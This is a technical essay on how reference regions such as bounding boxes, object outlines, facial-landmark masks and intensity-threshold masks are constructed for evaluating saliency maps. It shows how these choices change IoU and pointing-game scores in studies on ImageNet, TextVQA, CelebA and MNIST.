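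In the average ImageNet category, an object occupies 35.8% of the picture, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC. The share varies widely between classes. In PASCAL VOC, it is 7.3% for bottles and 46.8% for cats. Some ImageNet classes, such as "T-shirt", "spiderweb" and "manhole cover", average more than half the picture. The organisers left such classes out of a separate detection task, but the boxes for classification pictures still include them.

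*Restricting the Flow* (2020) presents a saliency method that limits the information passing through a network. It restricts its bounding box test to images whose boxes cover less than 33% of the input, which leaves 11,849 of the 50,000 validation images. That is fewer than expected given an average object size of 35.8%, and cropping may be part of the reason.

Bang and colleagues kept all the boxes in their comparison of 195 networks, and they suspect that some weak models scored well because ImageNet's boxes tend to be large. One of these, a small network with 63% accuracy, placed the peak of its map inside the box in 78% of pictures, while a much larger network with 85% accuracy did so in 45%. They describe the small network's maps as less focused.

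### Objects that fit a box badly

A bounding box can be much larger than the object it encloses. A flute modelled as a rectangle 200 pixels long and 10 wide covers 2,000 pixels. If it is tilted by 45 degrees, its box has sides of $(200 + 10)/\sqrt{2} \approx 148$ pixels and covers 22,050 pixels, so the flute fills about 9% of the box. The same flute held horizontally would fill its box completely, even though people would recognise it in the same way.

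A saliency map that marks the tilted flute exactly has an IoU of 0.09 with the box, while a round blob that touches all four sides has an IoU of 0.79. This difference affects how methods that tend to produce round shapes are scored. One example is the method of Karimzadeh and colleagues, which produces smooth outlines and which they acknowledge does not capture elongated objects well. It would lose points on a flute if scored against an outline, but might gain points if scored against the box.

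A bounding box can also include parts of the object that people don't need to recognise it. If they can recognise an animal from its face, for example, the rest of the box may show parts of its body that are unnecessary. Karjauv's experiments show something comparable in classifiers. Many networks calculate a label's score by averaging separate scores for each grid cell, so it is possible to see which label each cell supports. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave the right label in at least one boxed cell in 94.3% of pictures, but in only 33.7% of boxed cells overall. The box alone can't show whether the other cells contain background or uninformative parts of the object.

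The same experiments suggest that evidence may not have a fixed place. MaxViT, a network that also uses attention to exchange information across the picture, gave the right label in at least one cell outside the box in 90.3% of pictures. When Karjauv hid everything inside the box, this fell to 37.9%, so much of the evidence in the outer cells had apparently come from the object. A map calculated on such a grid may therefore highlight a cell outside the box because of information from inside it. The remaining 37.9% relates to models' use of background.

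ImageNet gives each picture one label and has boxes for that label only, but Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of the validation pictures deserve more than one label. For a picture labelled "computer mouse", they also list a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, among other things. The original label usually depends on the search query that retrieved the picture, and often doesn't match the most prominent object. If a classifier predicts "desk" based on the desk, its explanation map will miss the mouse's box, even though the prediction and the evidence are both valid. Calculating the map for the labelled class avoids this mismatch, but the map then explains a class that the classifier didn't predict.

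Volkov and colleagues also judge about 12% of the original labels to be incorrect. They find no object from any ImageNet class in 3.8% of the pictures, yet each of those pictures has at least one box.

Finally, some labels don't refer to a compact object. The organisers of the detection task removed "barbershop" and "hay" by hand as unsuitable, but both remain among the 1,000 classification labels and have boxes. A person might recognise a barbershop from the chairs, the mirrors and someone holding scissors. A box around all of these would probably cover most of the picture, so almost any map would fall inside it. The same problem arises with sports such as baseball, which a person can recognise from the bat, the glove, the field and the way the players stand. Boxes around the equipment leave out the players' posture, and a box around everything includes a lot of grass.

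### Outlines and masks from models

An outline excludes the background inside the box. For the tilted flute, this raises the IoU of a correct map from 0.09 to 1. Outlines also separate objects whose boxes overlap. The boxes of a horse and its rider may share so much area that a map for "horse" and a map for "person" both score well against either box, but the outlines of the horse and rider barely overlap.

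Replacing the box with an outline of the object helps little, because the outline still includes parts that nobody needs to identify the object. In the earlier example, the map of the dog's face had an IoU of 0.13 with the box. If the dog fills 60% of the box, switching to an outline raises the IoU to 0.21, and the same map still appears to miss most of the region.

In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) ran into both limits when they tested a detector for harbour seals in drone pictures. They scored three explanation methods on 76 pictures with 132 boxes, measuring the share of strongly highlighted pixels that fell inside the boxes and the share of boxes that contained the peak.

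| Method | Highlighted pixels inside boxes | Peak inside box |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 67.7% | 94.7% |
| HiResCAM | 58.6% | 69.7% |
| LIME | 48.8% | 92.4% |

LayerCAM and HiResCAM are variants of class activation mapping. Zhou and colleagues caution that scoring against a box may penalise a map for concentrating on part of the animal or for spilling slightly over the edge. Using an outline would fix neither problem, and it would penalise spilling more because an outline lies closer to the animal. Zhou and colleagues also masked the seals' bodies, which reduced the detector's confidence by 0.97 on average, and blurred them, which reduced it by only 0.27. The detector clearly depends on the seal, but masking the whole body can't show which parts would have been enough for a detection.

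In one sense, an object's entire outline is the right region. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained a second network to draw a separate mask for each class a classifier can predict. Their training objective favours masks that let the classifier identify the class from the visible part alone and that leave no clue to it in the rest of the picture. It also penalises large masks. A dog's face might meet the first requirement, but the second also requires covering the body and tail if the classifier could recognise the dog from them. These masks should therefore approach the whole object, and Stalder and colleagues score them with standard segmentation measures. An outline is thus a reasonable target for a map of everything informative but a poor one for a map of only what the classifier needs, so anyone who calls an outline a human explanation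 has to decide which of the two they mean.

When a dataset has no object outlines, a segmentation model can supply them. Segment Anything (SAM), a family of such models from Meta, can outline an object that a user marks with a point or a box, so existing ImageNet boxes could serve as prompts. Volkov and colleagues use the third version, SAM 3, to locate objects that a multimodal language model has named, and show the results to annotators as an optional reference. They have reason to keep it optional. In an earlier case study of difficult pictures on which GPT-4o disagreed with their annotators, the annotators accepted its answer or added it to theirs about half the time. Volkov and colleagues also warn that model predictions may nudge annotators' decisions. If nobody checks the generated masks, a segmentation mistake lowers the score of a correct saliency map, and the low score looks like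 a fault in the classifier.

Other models return boxes for a written description. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo et al., 2025) presents Rex-Omni, which can find a "red apple" among other apples. Rex-Omni gives each coordinate as a number from 0 to 999 relative to the picture's size, whereas Qwen2.5-VL, the model it builds on, gives pixels. In a picture 500 pixels wide, a relative coordinate of 400 means pixel 200, so a script that confuses the two conventions puts the region in the wrong place. Rex-Omni's training data include object parts, so a researcher could probably request the dog's head instead of the whole dog, but would still have to know that the head is the part people use.

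### Boxes tied to a question

Multimodal language models answer questions about pictures, and a box around each object is of little use to them because the relevant area changes with the question. Some datasets therefore mark where the answer is found. TextVQA, for example, has questions about writing in photographs, and researchers can match each question to the box that contains the answer text. These boxes can be much smaller than ImageNet's.

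In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) divided 4,370 TextVQA questions by the size of the answer box. Boxes in the small group cover less than 0.5% of the picture, and those in the large group cover 5% or more. They then gave each model the whole picture and an enlarged square crop around the box. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Small, picture only | Small, with crop | Large, picture only | Large, with crop |
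|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 | 69.6 | 45.3 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 | 70.0 | 50.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 75.6 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

The crop raised accuracy on small text by between 10 and 48 points, which suggests that the box contains evidence for the answer. The gain could come from helping the models find the text or from helping them read text they had already found.

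To separate these, Zhang and colleagues looked at attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different parts of its input. Some image patches receive a lot of attention whatever the question is, so they divided the attention $A(q)$ for question $q$ by the attention for a fixed request $q'$ to describe the picture. They then compared the answer box $B$ with all boxes $B'$ of the same size:

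$$A_{\text{rel}} = \frac{A(q)}{A(q')}, \qquad \text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{p \in B} A_{\text{rel}}(p)}{\operatorname{mean}_{B'} \sum_{p \in B'} A_{\text{rel}}(p)}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the answer box gets as much attention as an average box. All the boxes are the same size, so large regions gain no advantage. Dividing by the attention for the general request should also remove much of any constant bias towards the centre. In the four models whose attention Zhang and colleagues could inspect, the ratio was significantly above 1 in most layers, and it was similarly high for right and wrong answers. They conclude that the models mostly find the text but can't make out its details.

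In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern with a wider range of questions. They use Visual-CoT, a dataset whose evidence boxes they describe as human-annotated, and count an image patch as evidence if it overlaps a box. For each layer, they calculate the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evidence patch receives more attention than a randomly chosen non-evidence patch. The AUROC needs no threshold, and chance is 0.5 for a box of any size. They use it to select the 10% of layers that best locate evidence, and find that about 100 examples are enough for a stable choice.

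A separate comparison across the layers of LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models found that deep layers attended more to evidence than to other patches even when the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues say that such a model perceives the evidence but fails to use it. An attention weight doesn't show what the model took from a patch or whether it affected the answer, so a more cautious reading is that information from the right place was available to those layers. An auditor therefore can't infer from good agreement with the box that the answer is correct.

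Agreement also depends on the prompt. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) compares attention from the question's last word to the relevant boxes with attention from that word to the whole image. On TextVQA, asking a model to reason step by step dispersed its attention and lowered its accuracy compared with asking for a direct answer. A prompt that directed the model to the relevant region improved both.

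*ConFoThinking* (2026) finds that models asked to draw a bounding box may attend to the right region but output the wrong coordinates. They generate coordinates as text, one token at a time, so a small numerical error can shift the box a long way. A wrong box is therefore weak evidence that the model attended to the wrong region.

*VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for the visual evidence that models give, distinguishes several kinds of failure. A model may mark a neighbouring but incorrect area, mark only part of the evidence, or spread its attention over prominent objects and background. The last failure occurs with concepts that depend on relations between several things, the multimodal counterpart of the baseball game. The models scored low on how much of the evidence they covered, even when the areas they marked overlapped the target.

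Question-specific boxes come closer to a human explanation than object boxes do, at least for reading, because a person has to look at a word to read it. But a person may need to look at more than the answer's location. For the question "What is written on the sign to the left of the door?", the answer box surrounds the sign, but a person also has to find the door. *VISTAQA* (2026) aims for a fuller region by outlining the visual evidence required to support each answer. It also includes questions about things absent from the picture. For these, the correct region is empty, so computing ground truth coverage would require dividing by zero, and IoU is 0 for any model that marks even one pixel. Such questions need a separate score for recognising that there is nothing to mark.

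Sometimes a model, rather than a person, chooses the evidence. *Faithful-MR1* (2026), which trains models to attend to relevant areas, uses boxes drawn by Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini receives the picture, the question and the correct answer, with instructions to box only what is strictly required to verify that answer. These boxes fit the question better than an object box would, but they show what another model selects to justify an answer it already has.

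## Regions built from facial landmarks

Even a box drawn tightly around a face includes areas that have little to do with a smile, such as the forehead and hairline. Researchers who want a smaller region use landmarks, which are annotated points at fixed places on the face. CelebA has five for every picture: the two eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth. Automatic detectors often return 68, which trace the brows, eyes, nose, lips and jaw.

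### From points to a mask

A landmark is a pair of coordinates and has no area, so a researcher builds a region by choosing the landmarks relevant to the decision, joining them, and adding a margin. Joining landmarks that trace the lips gives a polygon, but joining two mouth corners gives only a line, so the region's height depends entirely on the margin the researcher chooses.

Let $d$ be the distance between the corners. A simple region is a rectangle centred halfway between them, with

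$$\text{width} = d + 2m, \qquad \text{height} = h,$$

where $m$ is the margin on each side. CelebA's aligned pictures are 178 pixels wide and 218 high, or 38,804 pixels in total. Suppose the mouth corners are 34 pixels apart. With a margin of 8.5 pixels on each side and a height of 20, the rectangle measures 51 by 20 pixels and covers 2.6% of the picture. Doubling the margins and the height gives 68 by 40 pixels, or 7.0%. Both are defensible. The smaller rectangle fits closed lips, while the larger one leaves room for an open mouth and takes in some skin around it.

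The choice of rectangle can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose one model's salient area is exactly the smaller rectangle, and another's is a block of 68 by 60 pixels that has the same centre but extends towards the nose and chin.

| Salient area | IoU with the 51 by 20 region | IoU with the 68 by 40 region |
|---|---|---|
| 51 by 20 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 68 by 60 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The pointing game is just as sensitive. A peak 15 pixels above the line between the corners misses the smaller region but hits the larger one.

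Coarse saliency maps can make a small region impossible to hit. Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 produces a 7 by 7 grid for an input of 224 by 224 pixels, and the usual linear interpolation puts the peak of the enlarged map at the centre of a cell. The centres are 32 pixels apart. The smaller mouth region is about 21 pixels high after resizing, so at roughly a third of the possible vertical positions it lies between two rows of centres and a hit is impossible. Because CelebA's faces are aligned, the mouths lie at similar heights from picture to picture, and the misses would not average out. The larger region is 41 pixels high after resizing and always contains at least one row of centres.

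Researchers also have to decide whether the margin is a fixed number of pixels or a proportion of $d$. A fixed margin covers too much of a small face. A proportional margin adapts to the size of the face, but it also makes the region's size depend on the label, because the corners of the mouth move apart in a smile. If $d$ grows from 30 to 38 pixels and the whole rectangle grows with it, the area and the chance of a random hit both increase by 60%. Smiling faces would then show better agreement even if the model's saliency were random. A smile also lifts the corners relative to the middle of the lips, so a flat rectangle centred on the corners may cut off part of the lower lip.

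### A smile classifier that learned hair colour

Bang and colleagues used a region built from the two mouth corners to look for a bias. They report that people with black hair in CelebA are more likely to be smiling than people with blond hair, and they exaggerated this correlation. They kept only pictures of people with black or blond hair, in equal numbers, and made black hair with a smile and blond hair without one outnumber the other two combinations by 100 to 1 in the training data and 10 to 1 in the test data. They trained one ResNet-50 on this biased set and another on a balanced set, in which both hair colours appeared equally often with and without a smile.

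| Trained on | Accuracy, biased test set | Accuracy, balanced test set | IoU with mouth | Peak in mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 91.8% | 92.4% | 0.175 | 26.3% |
| Biased data | 93.6% | 66.2% | 0.005 | 0% |

The mouth scores come from applying Grad-CAM to the biased test set, which represents the data a developer would normally have. The biased model is slightly more accurate on that set, but the other model has better mouth scores. A developer can calculate these scores without suspecting hair colour. The balanced test set also reveals the problem, but building it requires knowing which variable to balance.

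Bang and colleagues' conclusion that the biased model never relies on the mouth is too strong. A model that used only hair colour would get everyone in the two rare groups wrong and score 50% on the balanced set. The biased model was right for 15% of one rare group, 47% of the other and nearly everyone in the common groups. Its answers therefore differed between smiling and unsmiling people with the same hair colour, so it must have used the expression, or something correlated with it, to some extent. The pointing game misses such secondary evidence, and so does the IoU used here, because it excludes everything below half the maximum saliency.

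The balanced model also scores lower than one might expect, with its peak outside the mouth region in 73.7% of pictures. Bang and colleagues show examples with saliency on the cheeks and eyes, which they accept as valid evidence of a smile, and they suggest extending the region to the whole face if developers agree. Their paper doesn't give the height or margin of the mouth region, so some of the misses could be peaks just beyond its edge, and readers can't work out the chance level. A score of 26.3% is ten times chance if the region covers 2.6% of the picture, but less than four times chance if it covers 7.0%.

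### Three models from the same data

In a second experiment, Bang and colleagues trained three replicates of the smile classifier on the balanced data and scored them against outlines of facial parts from CelebAMask-HQ, a version of CelebA with segmented faces. The table shows how often the peak fell in each part.

| Model | Accuracy | Hair | Eyes | Mouth | Nose | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
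| A | 93% | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.840 | 0.020 | 0.994 |
| B | 92% | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.543 | 1.000 |
| C | 93% | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.390 | 0.298 | 0.999 |

The skin region contains every other region except the hair, and it is so large that nearly every peak falls inside it. Bang and colleagues interpret the remaining columns as evidence that the models reason differently, with model A relying on the mouth, B on the nose, and C on both. They suggest using these differences to choose a model, for instance avoiding A where people wear masks.

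These results weaken the interpretation of the first experiment. Model B was trained on data without the hair bias, yet its mouth score is 0.002, practically the same as the biased model's 0. A near-zero mouth score is therefore not specific to that bias. The biased and balanced models differed by 26 points, while A and B differ by 84 after training on the same data. With only one model in each condition, the first experiment can't separate the effect of the bias from ordinary variation between training runs. Comparing several biased models with several balanced ones would settle this.

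The two experiments also use different mouth masks, a region around two corner points in one and an outline of the mouth in the other. The balanced model's 26.3% therefore cannot be placed on the scale from 0.002 to 0.84.

Scoring the biased model against the hair would test for the bias more directly. All three replicates have hair scores of 0.002 or less, so a high score would stand out. Bang and colleagues did the equivalent for their digit classifiers by using the added coloured square as a region. For the biased smile classifier, they show example maps with saliency on the hair or an eyebrow but report no hair score for the whole dataset.

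It is also uncertain how far B ignores the mouth. If the tip of the nose is 20 pixels above the middle of the mouth, the two are less than one Grad-CAM cell apart. Each cell combines information from a much larger area of the input, so a cell centred on the nose can respond to the mouth or to the folds that a smile makes in the cheeks. About 43% of B's peaks fall on skin outside the eyes, mouth and nose, which could well be the cheeks. A finer saliency method, or hiding the mouth and measuring the change in accuracy, would show more about this than the nose score does.

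### A mask for every attribute

CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, from "smiling" to "wearing earrings", and a researcher can define a region for each. In *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024) marked the regions they expected a classifier to use. They used landmarks to select frontal faces, in which the nose point was within a tenth of the eye-to-mouth distance from the line joining the middle of the eyes to the middle of the mouth. Of the 19,962 test pictures, 10,458 passed. Landmark regions are easiest to compare on frontal faces, because turning the head shortens the distance between the mouth corners and can hide one of them.

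Their score is the share of Grad-CAM's saliency inside the mask, the same quantity as relevance mass accuracy. For a network trained on the original data, the score was 0.56 when the network predicted a smile and 0.99 when it predicted "male". Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing such values across attributes because the masks differ in size. A mask for "male" can reasonably include the entire face, which almost guarantees a high score.

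Zhang and colleagues compare the same attribute under different conditions, which keeps the mask constant. "Heavy makeup" applies to 38% of the faces. When the network predicted makeup, 62% of the saliency lay inside the mask, but when it predicted none, only 24% did. For many attributes where one answer is common and the other rare, the maps for the common answer highlighted the corners of the picture or were blank. They explain this by the network's bias term, a constant that it adds to every score. If most faces lack an attribute, the network can predict "no" by default and "yes" only when it detects evidence. After they gave the rare answers more weight in training, the share of saliency inside the mask for "no makeup" rose to 59%.

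A landmark score can therefore be low even without a shortcut or ordinary variation between training runs, because a default answer may have no supporting evidence anywhere in the picture. Zhang and colleagues score a blank map as 0, the same as a map that lies entirely on the background. It also isn't obvious which region a person would use for answers such as "no earrings". A person would probably check the ears, but a network can also use the rest of the face to estimate gender, which correlates with earrings.

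### Boxes for facial movements

More detailed methods start from the Facial Action Coding System, which divides facial expressions into visible movements called action units, each produced by one muscle or a group of muscles. For example, action unit 4 lowers the brows and action unit 12 pulls the corners of the lips. A researcher can define a region for each action unit and combine the regions when an expression involves several units.

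Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition*, studied action units that can indicate pain, aiming to help patients who can't describe it. They used a program to locate 68 landmarks on each face and drew a box for each action unit from selected landmarks. They then calculated a saliency map with layer-wise relevance propagation and measured the share of positive relevance inside the box. They averaged this share over correctly detected action units in three datasets: the Actor Study and CK+, which contain posed expressions, and UNBC, which shows patients with shoulder pain.

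| Action unit | Actor Study | CK+ | UNBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, brow lowerer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 6, cheek raiser | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 7, lid tightener | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 9, nose wrinkler | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 10, upper lip raiser | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 25, lips part | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 26, jaw drop | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 27, mouth stretch | 0.49 | 0.34 | – |

Rieger and colleagues note that the share rarely exceeds 0.5 by much, and they conclude that the network's decisions are not reasonable given domain knowledge. The shares alone can't support this, because the paper doesn't report the areas of the boxes. If the brow box covers 12% of the picture, a share of 0.50 gives a corrected score of 0.43, but if the box covers 40%, the corrected score is only 0.17. Better evidence comes from examples where the network correctly detected lowered brows but much of the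 relevance lay on the white background in the lower part of the picture, which is not part of the brow whatever margin is used.

Comparisons within a row are safer, provided the boxes cover similar proportions of the face in each dataset. For the nose wrinkler, the share of relevance inside the box is 0.36 in the Actor Study and 0.74 in CK+, so something about the pictures changes where the relevance falls. But a high share doesn't mean that the network detects the movement well. The nose wrinkler has the highest share of any movement on UNBC, 0.69, but an F1 score of only 0.09. (F1 combines the proportion of detections that are correct with the proportion of cases detected.) The table includes only correct detections, so the network's many mistakes don't affect the shares.

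### Maps for whole expressions

Belharbi, Pedersoli and colleagues (2024), in *Guided Interpretable Facial Expression Recognition via Spatial Action Unit Cues*, build one region for an entire expression. They use a codebook that lists the action units for each basic emotion. For happiness, these are raised cheeks, pulled lip corners and parted lips. They look up the action units for the image's label and locate them on the face using 68 detected landmarks. No landmark lies on the cheek, so they estimate its position from one landmark below the eye and another on the jaw. The result is a heatmap $A$ with values between 0 and 1, high around these action units and close to 0 elsewhere.

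The map depends on the label, so the same face would get a different region if an annotator had labelled it "surprise" instead of "fear". The map also marks every place listed in the codebook entry, whether or not the movement is visible. For example, a person smiling with closed lips still gets a region for parted lips. Belharbi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the action units may be inactive, and propose annotating or detecting the active ones as an alternative that would take more resources.

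They compare $A$ with the network's own attention map $T$, which is the average of the feature maps at one layer, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(T, A) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} T_{ij} A_{ij}}{\lVert T\rVert_2\,\lVert A\rVert_2}.$$

This needs no threshold, but its chance level is easy to overlook. If $A$ were a binary mask covering a share $p$ of the picture, a uniform $T$ would score $\sqrt{p}$, or 0.5 for a mask covering 25%. Before any intervention, eleven networks scored between 0.38 and 0.63 on RAF-DB, a dataset of expressions in everyday photographs. Some of these scores may be no better than a uniform map's, depending on how much of the face the maps cover.

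Belharbi and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards similarity between $T$ and $A$. APViT had been the most accurate network and had the lowest agreement. With the new term, its score rose from 0.38 to 0.85 while its accuracy stayed at 91%. Networks with the same accuracy on RAF-DB can therefore have very different attention maps, much as the accuracy of the smile classifiers didn't indicate whether the peak was on the mouth or the nose.

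The experiment doesn't establish that the retrained network bases its decisions on action units. The objective rewards the average of the feature maps for having the right shape, which a network could achieve with some feature maps while relying on others for its answer. Class activation maps, which depend on the predicted class, give some evidence that the basis for the network's predictions changed too. In a ResNet-50, their similarity to $A$ rose from 0.55 to 0.70, less than the attention map's rise from 0.57 to 0.85.

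Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024) used binary regions in a larger comparison of networks, *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*. They trained twelve networks to recognise six expressions and explained the predictions with LIME. To compare different faces, they connected the landmarks into a mesh of triangles and stretched each face and its saliency map to fit a standard face. They then averaged the maps for each network and expression, thresholded the averages, and compared them with "Ekman masks", named after the psychologist Paul Ekman. Each mask marks the landmarks or mesh triangles where the expression's action units occur.

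The average IoU was 0.25, with the highest score for disgust (0.42) and the lowest for fear (0.18) and happiness (0.19). Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that people and networks recognise expressions in ways that match only to a limited extent. Yet they found that the average map for happiness centred on the mouth, which they considered sensible because happy people smile. The low score for happiness probably has to do with the mask, which includes the raised cheeks as well as the pulled lip corners. Cheeks have few landmarks, so the triangles there are large, and marking one adds a lot of area to the mask.

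They also found that precision was 3 points higher than recall on average, and infer that the networks focus on smaller regions than people do. However, no people took part in this comparison. The codebook, the spacing of the landmarks and the rules for merging triangles determined the size of the "human" region, so the finding is about the masks rather than people.

### The location of a point and its meaning

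All these constructions depend on accurate landmarks. Researchers can check accuracy by comparing detected points with manually marked ones, or test the effect of errors by moving the points and repeating the analysis. In the mouth example, a vertical error of 5 pixels reduces the region's IoU with its correct position to 0.6 if the region is 20 pixels high, and to 0.78 if it is 40 pixels high. A wider margin reduces the effect of such errors but raises the chance level.

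Sánchez-Lozano, Tzimiropoulos and Valstar (2018), in *Joint Action Unit localisation and intensity estimation through heatmap regression*, tested a related kind of robustness. They trained a network to output a heatmap for each action unit, with two or three soft spots whose height and width grow with the strength of the movement. At test time, they added random errors to the landmarks used to align the faces. Performance declined noticeably only when the errors had a standard deviation of about 13 pixels or more in 256 by 256 pixel images. Presumably it helped that the network was trained with small landmark errors. A fixed mask doesn't have this tolerance, because landmark errors put it in the wrong place.

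The other assumption is that the codebook lists what observers use. Testing this requires experiments with observers, and better landmark detection can't replace them. Sánchez-Lozano and colleagues placed their spots by visually inspecting where each movement changes the face, and they describe the choice as open to interpretation. Even perfect placement would only show where a movement is visible. The coding system records movements so that trained coders can describe a face consistently, but an ordinary observer may recognise happiness from the mouth alone, without looking at the cheeks. Codebooks also differ in the movements they list for an emotion. The one that Belharbi and colleagues use includes parted lips for happiness, and the one behind the Ekman masks doesn't.

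The standard 68 facial landmarks are dense around the eyes and lips and absent from the cheeks, forehead and hair, because they mark places that annotators and programs can find reliably. A region built from them tends to be biased towards those places, regardless of where people look.

The bird dataset CUB uses points to mark up to 15 parts on each bird, such as the beak, crown, wings and tail, and records which are visible. A researcher can turn a point into a region by drawing a circle around it, but the point doesn't show how large the part is, and a radius that suits a beak is far too small for a wing. Birds also appear in many poses, so the radius has to scale with the bird's size, and the regions can't rely on alignment as they can in CelebA.

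Choosing the parts is harder for birds than for a smile because the informative part varies by species. A ring-billed gull has a black band on its beak that distinguishes it from similar gulls, while a scissor-tailed flycatcher is recognisable by its tail. A field guide could serve as the codebook, but it would have the same weakness as a codebook of expressions. It lists the marks experts recommend checking, and a birdwatcher who knows the species well may recognise it from its overall shape before seeing any of them. Using all 15 points avoids the choice, but joining them produces little more than a rough outline of the bird.

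## Foreground pixels selected by an intensity threshold

MNIST has no boxes and no landmarks, only a label for each picture, but brightness alone separates its digits from the background. A researcher can therefore calculate a region without anyone having marked a location. Let $I_{ij}$ be the intensity of pixel $(i,j)$, from 0 for black to 255 for white. For a threshold $t$, the foreground mask is

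$$H_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } I_{ij} > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Bang and colleagues, who use this rule for MNIST, don't report a value for $t$.

### Two thresholds on one digit

If every pixel were fully black or fully white, any $t$ from 0 to 254 would give the same mask. MNIST digits have grey edges, however, so the threshold determines how thick the strokes are. This invented 4 also has grey edges, and its two arms almost meet at the top:

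$$I = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 150 & 60 & 70 & 180 & 0 \\ 80 & 240 & 0 & 0 & 230 & 60 \\ 90 & 250 & 0 & 0 & 240 & 70 \\ 50 & 220 & 200 & 210 & 250 & 60 \\ 0 & 40 & 60 & 90 & 240 & 50 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 60 & 230 & 40 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 50 & 190 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The masks for $t = 127$ and $t = 0$ are

$$H_{127} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0&1&0 \\ 0&1&0&0&1&0 \\ 0&1&0&0&1&0 \\ 0&1&1&1&1&0 \\ 0&0&0&0&1&0 \\ 0&0&0&0&1&0 \\ 0&0&0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{0} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1&1&1&0 \\ 1&1&0&0&1&1 \\ 1&1&0&0&1&1 \\ 1&1&1&1&1&1 \\ 0&1&1&1&1&1 \\ 0&0&0&1&1&1 \\ 0&0&0&1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

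The first mask has 13 pixels and the second has 28, so their IoU is 0.46. A random point hits the first mask 31% of the time and the second 67%. The lower threshold also includes the two faint pixels between the arms, which close the gap and turn the 4 into a 9. A threshold of 200 would drop pixels from the crossbar and break it.

The threshold also has to be defined on the original intensities, because networks often receive rescaled images. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) rescales MNIST so that black becomes −0.42 and white becomes 2.82. On that scale, 0 corresponds to an original intensity of about 33, so a script that keeps all positive pixels selects thinner digits from the rescaled images than from the originals.

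### Boxes and contours

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, draw a box around all pixels with an intensity above 0. The box includes the gap in a 4, the centre of a 0 and any empty corners around the digit. Only the outermost of these pixels affect the box's size, so a single faint speck outside the digit can enlarge it.

They used these boxes to criticise the pointing game. They trained a sparse linear classifier, in which most weights are zero and each pixel contributes its weight times its value to a class score. The largest contribution fell inside the box in 100% of pictures. They then changed the top-left pixel's weights so that it made the largest contribution to every class score. This raised all the scores by the same amount, so the predictions and their 79.51% accuracy didn't change, but the pointing score fell to 0%.

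As in the husky example, a correct explanation misses the region. But this result depends on explaining each class score separately. A map of why one class beat another would subtract one class's contributions from the other's, and the corner would cancel out. The corner also needs a value other than 0, because a weight multiplied by 0 contributes nothing. Wang and Wang presumably rescaled their pictures, since a black corner would be nonzero on Tan's scale but 0 on the original one.

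*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) extends the region outwards instead. Its software generates pictures of geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, and the mask consists of the shape plus a contour around it, 3 pixels wide by default. The contour is included because a network may detect edges, and one side of an edge lies in the background. It enlarges a square of 100 by 100 pixels by only 12%, but it would enlarge a handwritten stroke 20 pixels long and 3 wide from 60 pixels to 234. It would also fill any gap of up to 6 pixels between two strokes.

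These rules give very different regions for the same digit 4 on the small grid, where a contour 1 pixel wide is enough to show the effect. The gap is the six pixels between the arms.

| Region | Pixels (of 42) | Gap pixels included (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity above 127 | 13 | 0 |
| Intensity above 0 | 28 | 2 |
| Intensity above 127, plus a 1-pixel contour | 36 | 6 |
| Box around all non-zero pixels | 42 | 6 |

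### A coloured square in the corner

Bang and colleagues used the threshold rule to test whether agreement scores can reveal a shortcut. They added a 5-by-5 square of coloured pixels to the top-left corner of every MNIST picture. In one version of the dataset, the square's colour matched the digit (red for 0, orange for 1 and so on), and in the other it was random. They trained a small convolutional network on each version and calculated saliency with vanilla gradients.

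| Trained on | Accuracy, matching colours | Accuracy, random colours | Peak in digit | Peak in square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0% |
| Matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 93.7% |

The digit scores come from the pictures with matching colours, and the square scores come from the pictures with random colours. IoU gives the same ranking. With the digit, IoU is 0.294 for the network trained on random colours and 0.087 for the other network. With the square, it is 0.001 and 0.222, respectively.

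On the matching pictures, the network that learned the shortcut is slightly more accurate, but the other network has clearly better digit scores. The square score of 93.7% shows why. It can't be due to chance, because the square covers only 25 of the picture's 784 pixels, or 3.2%.

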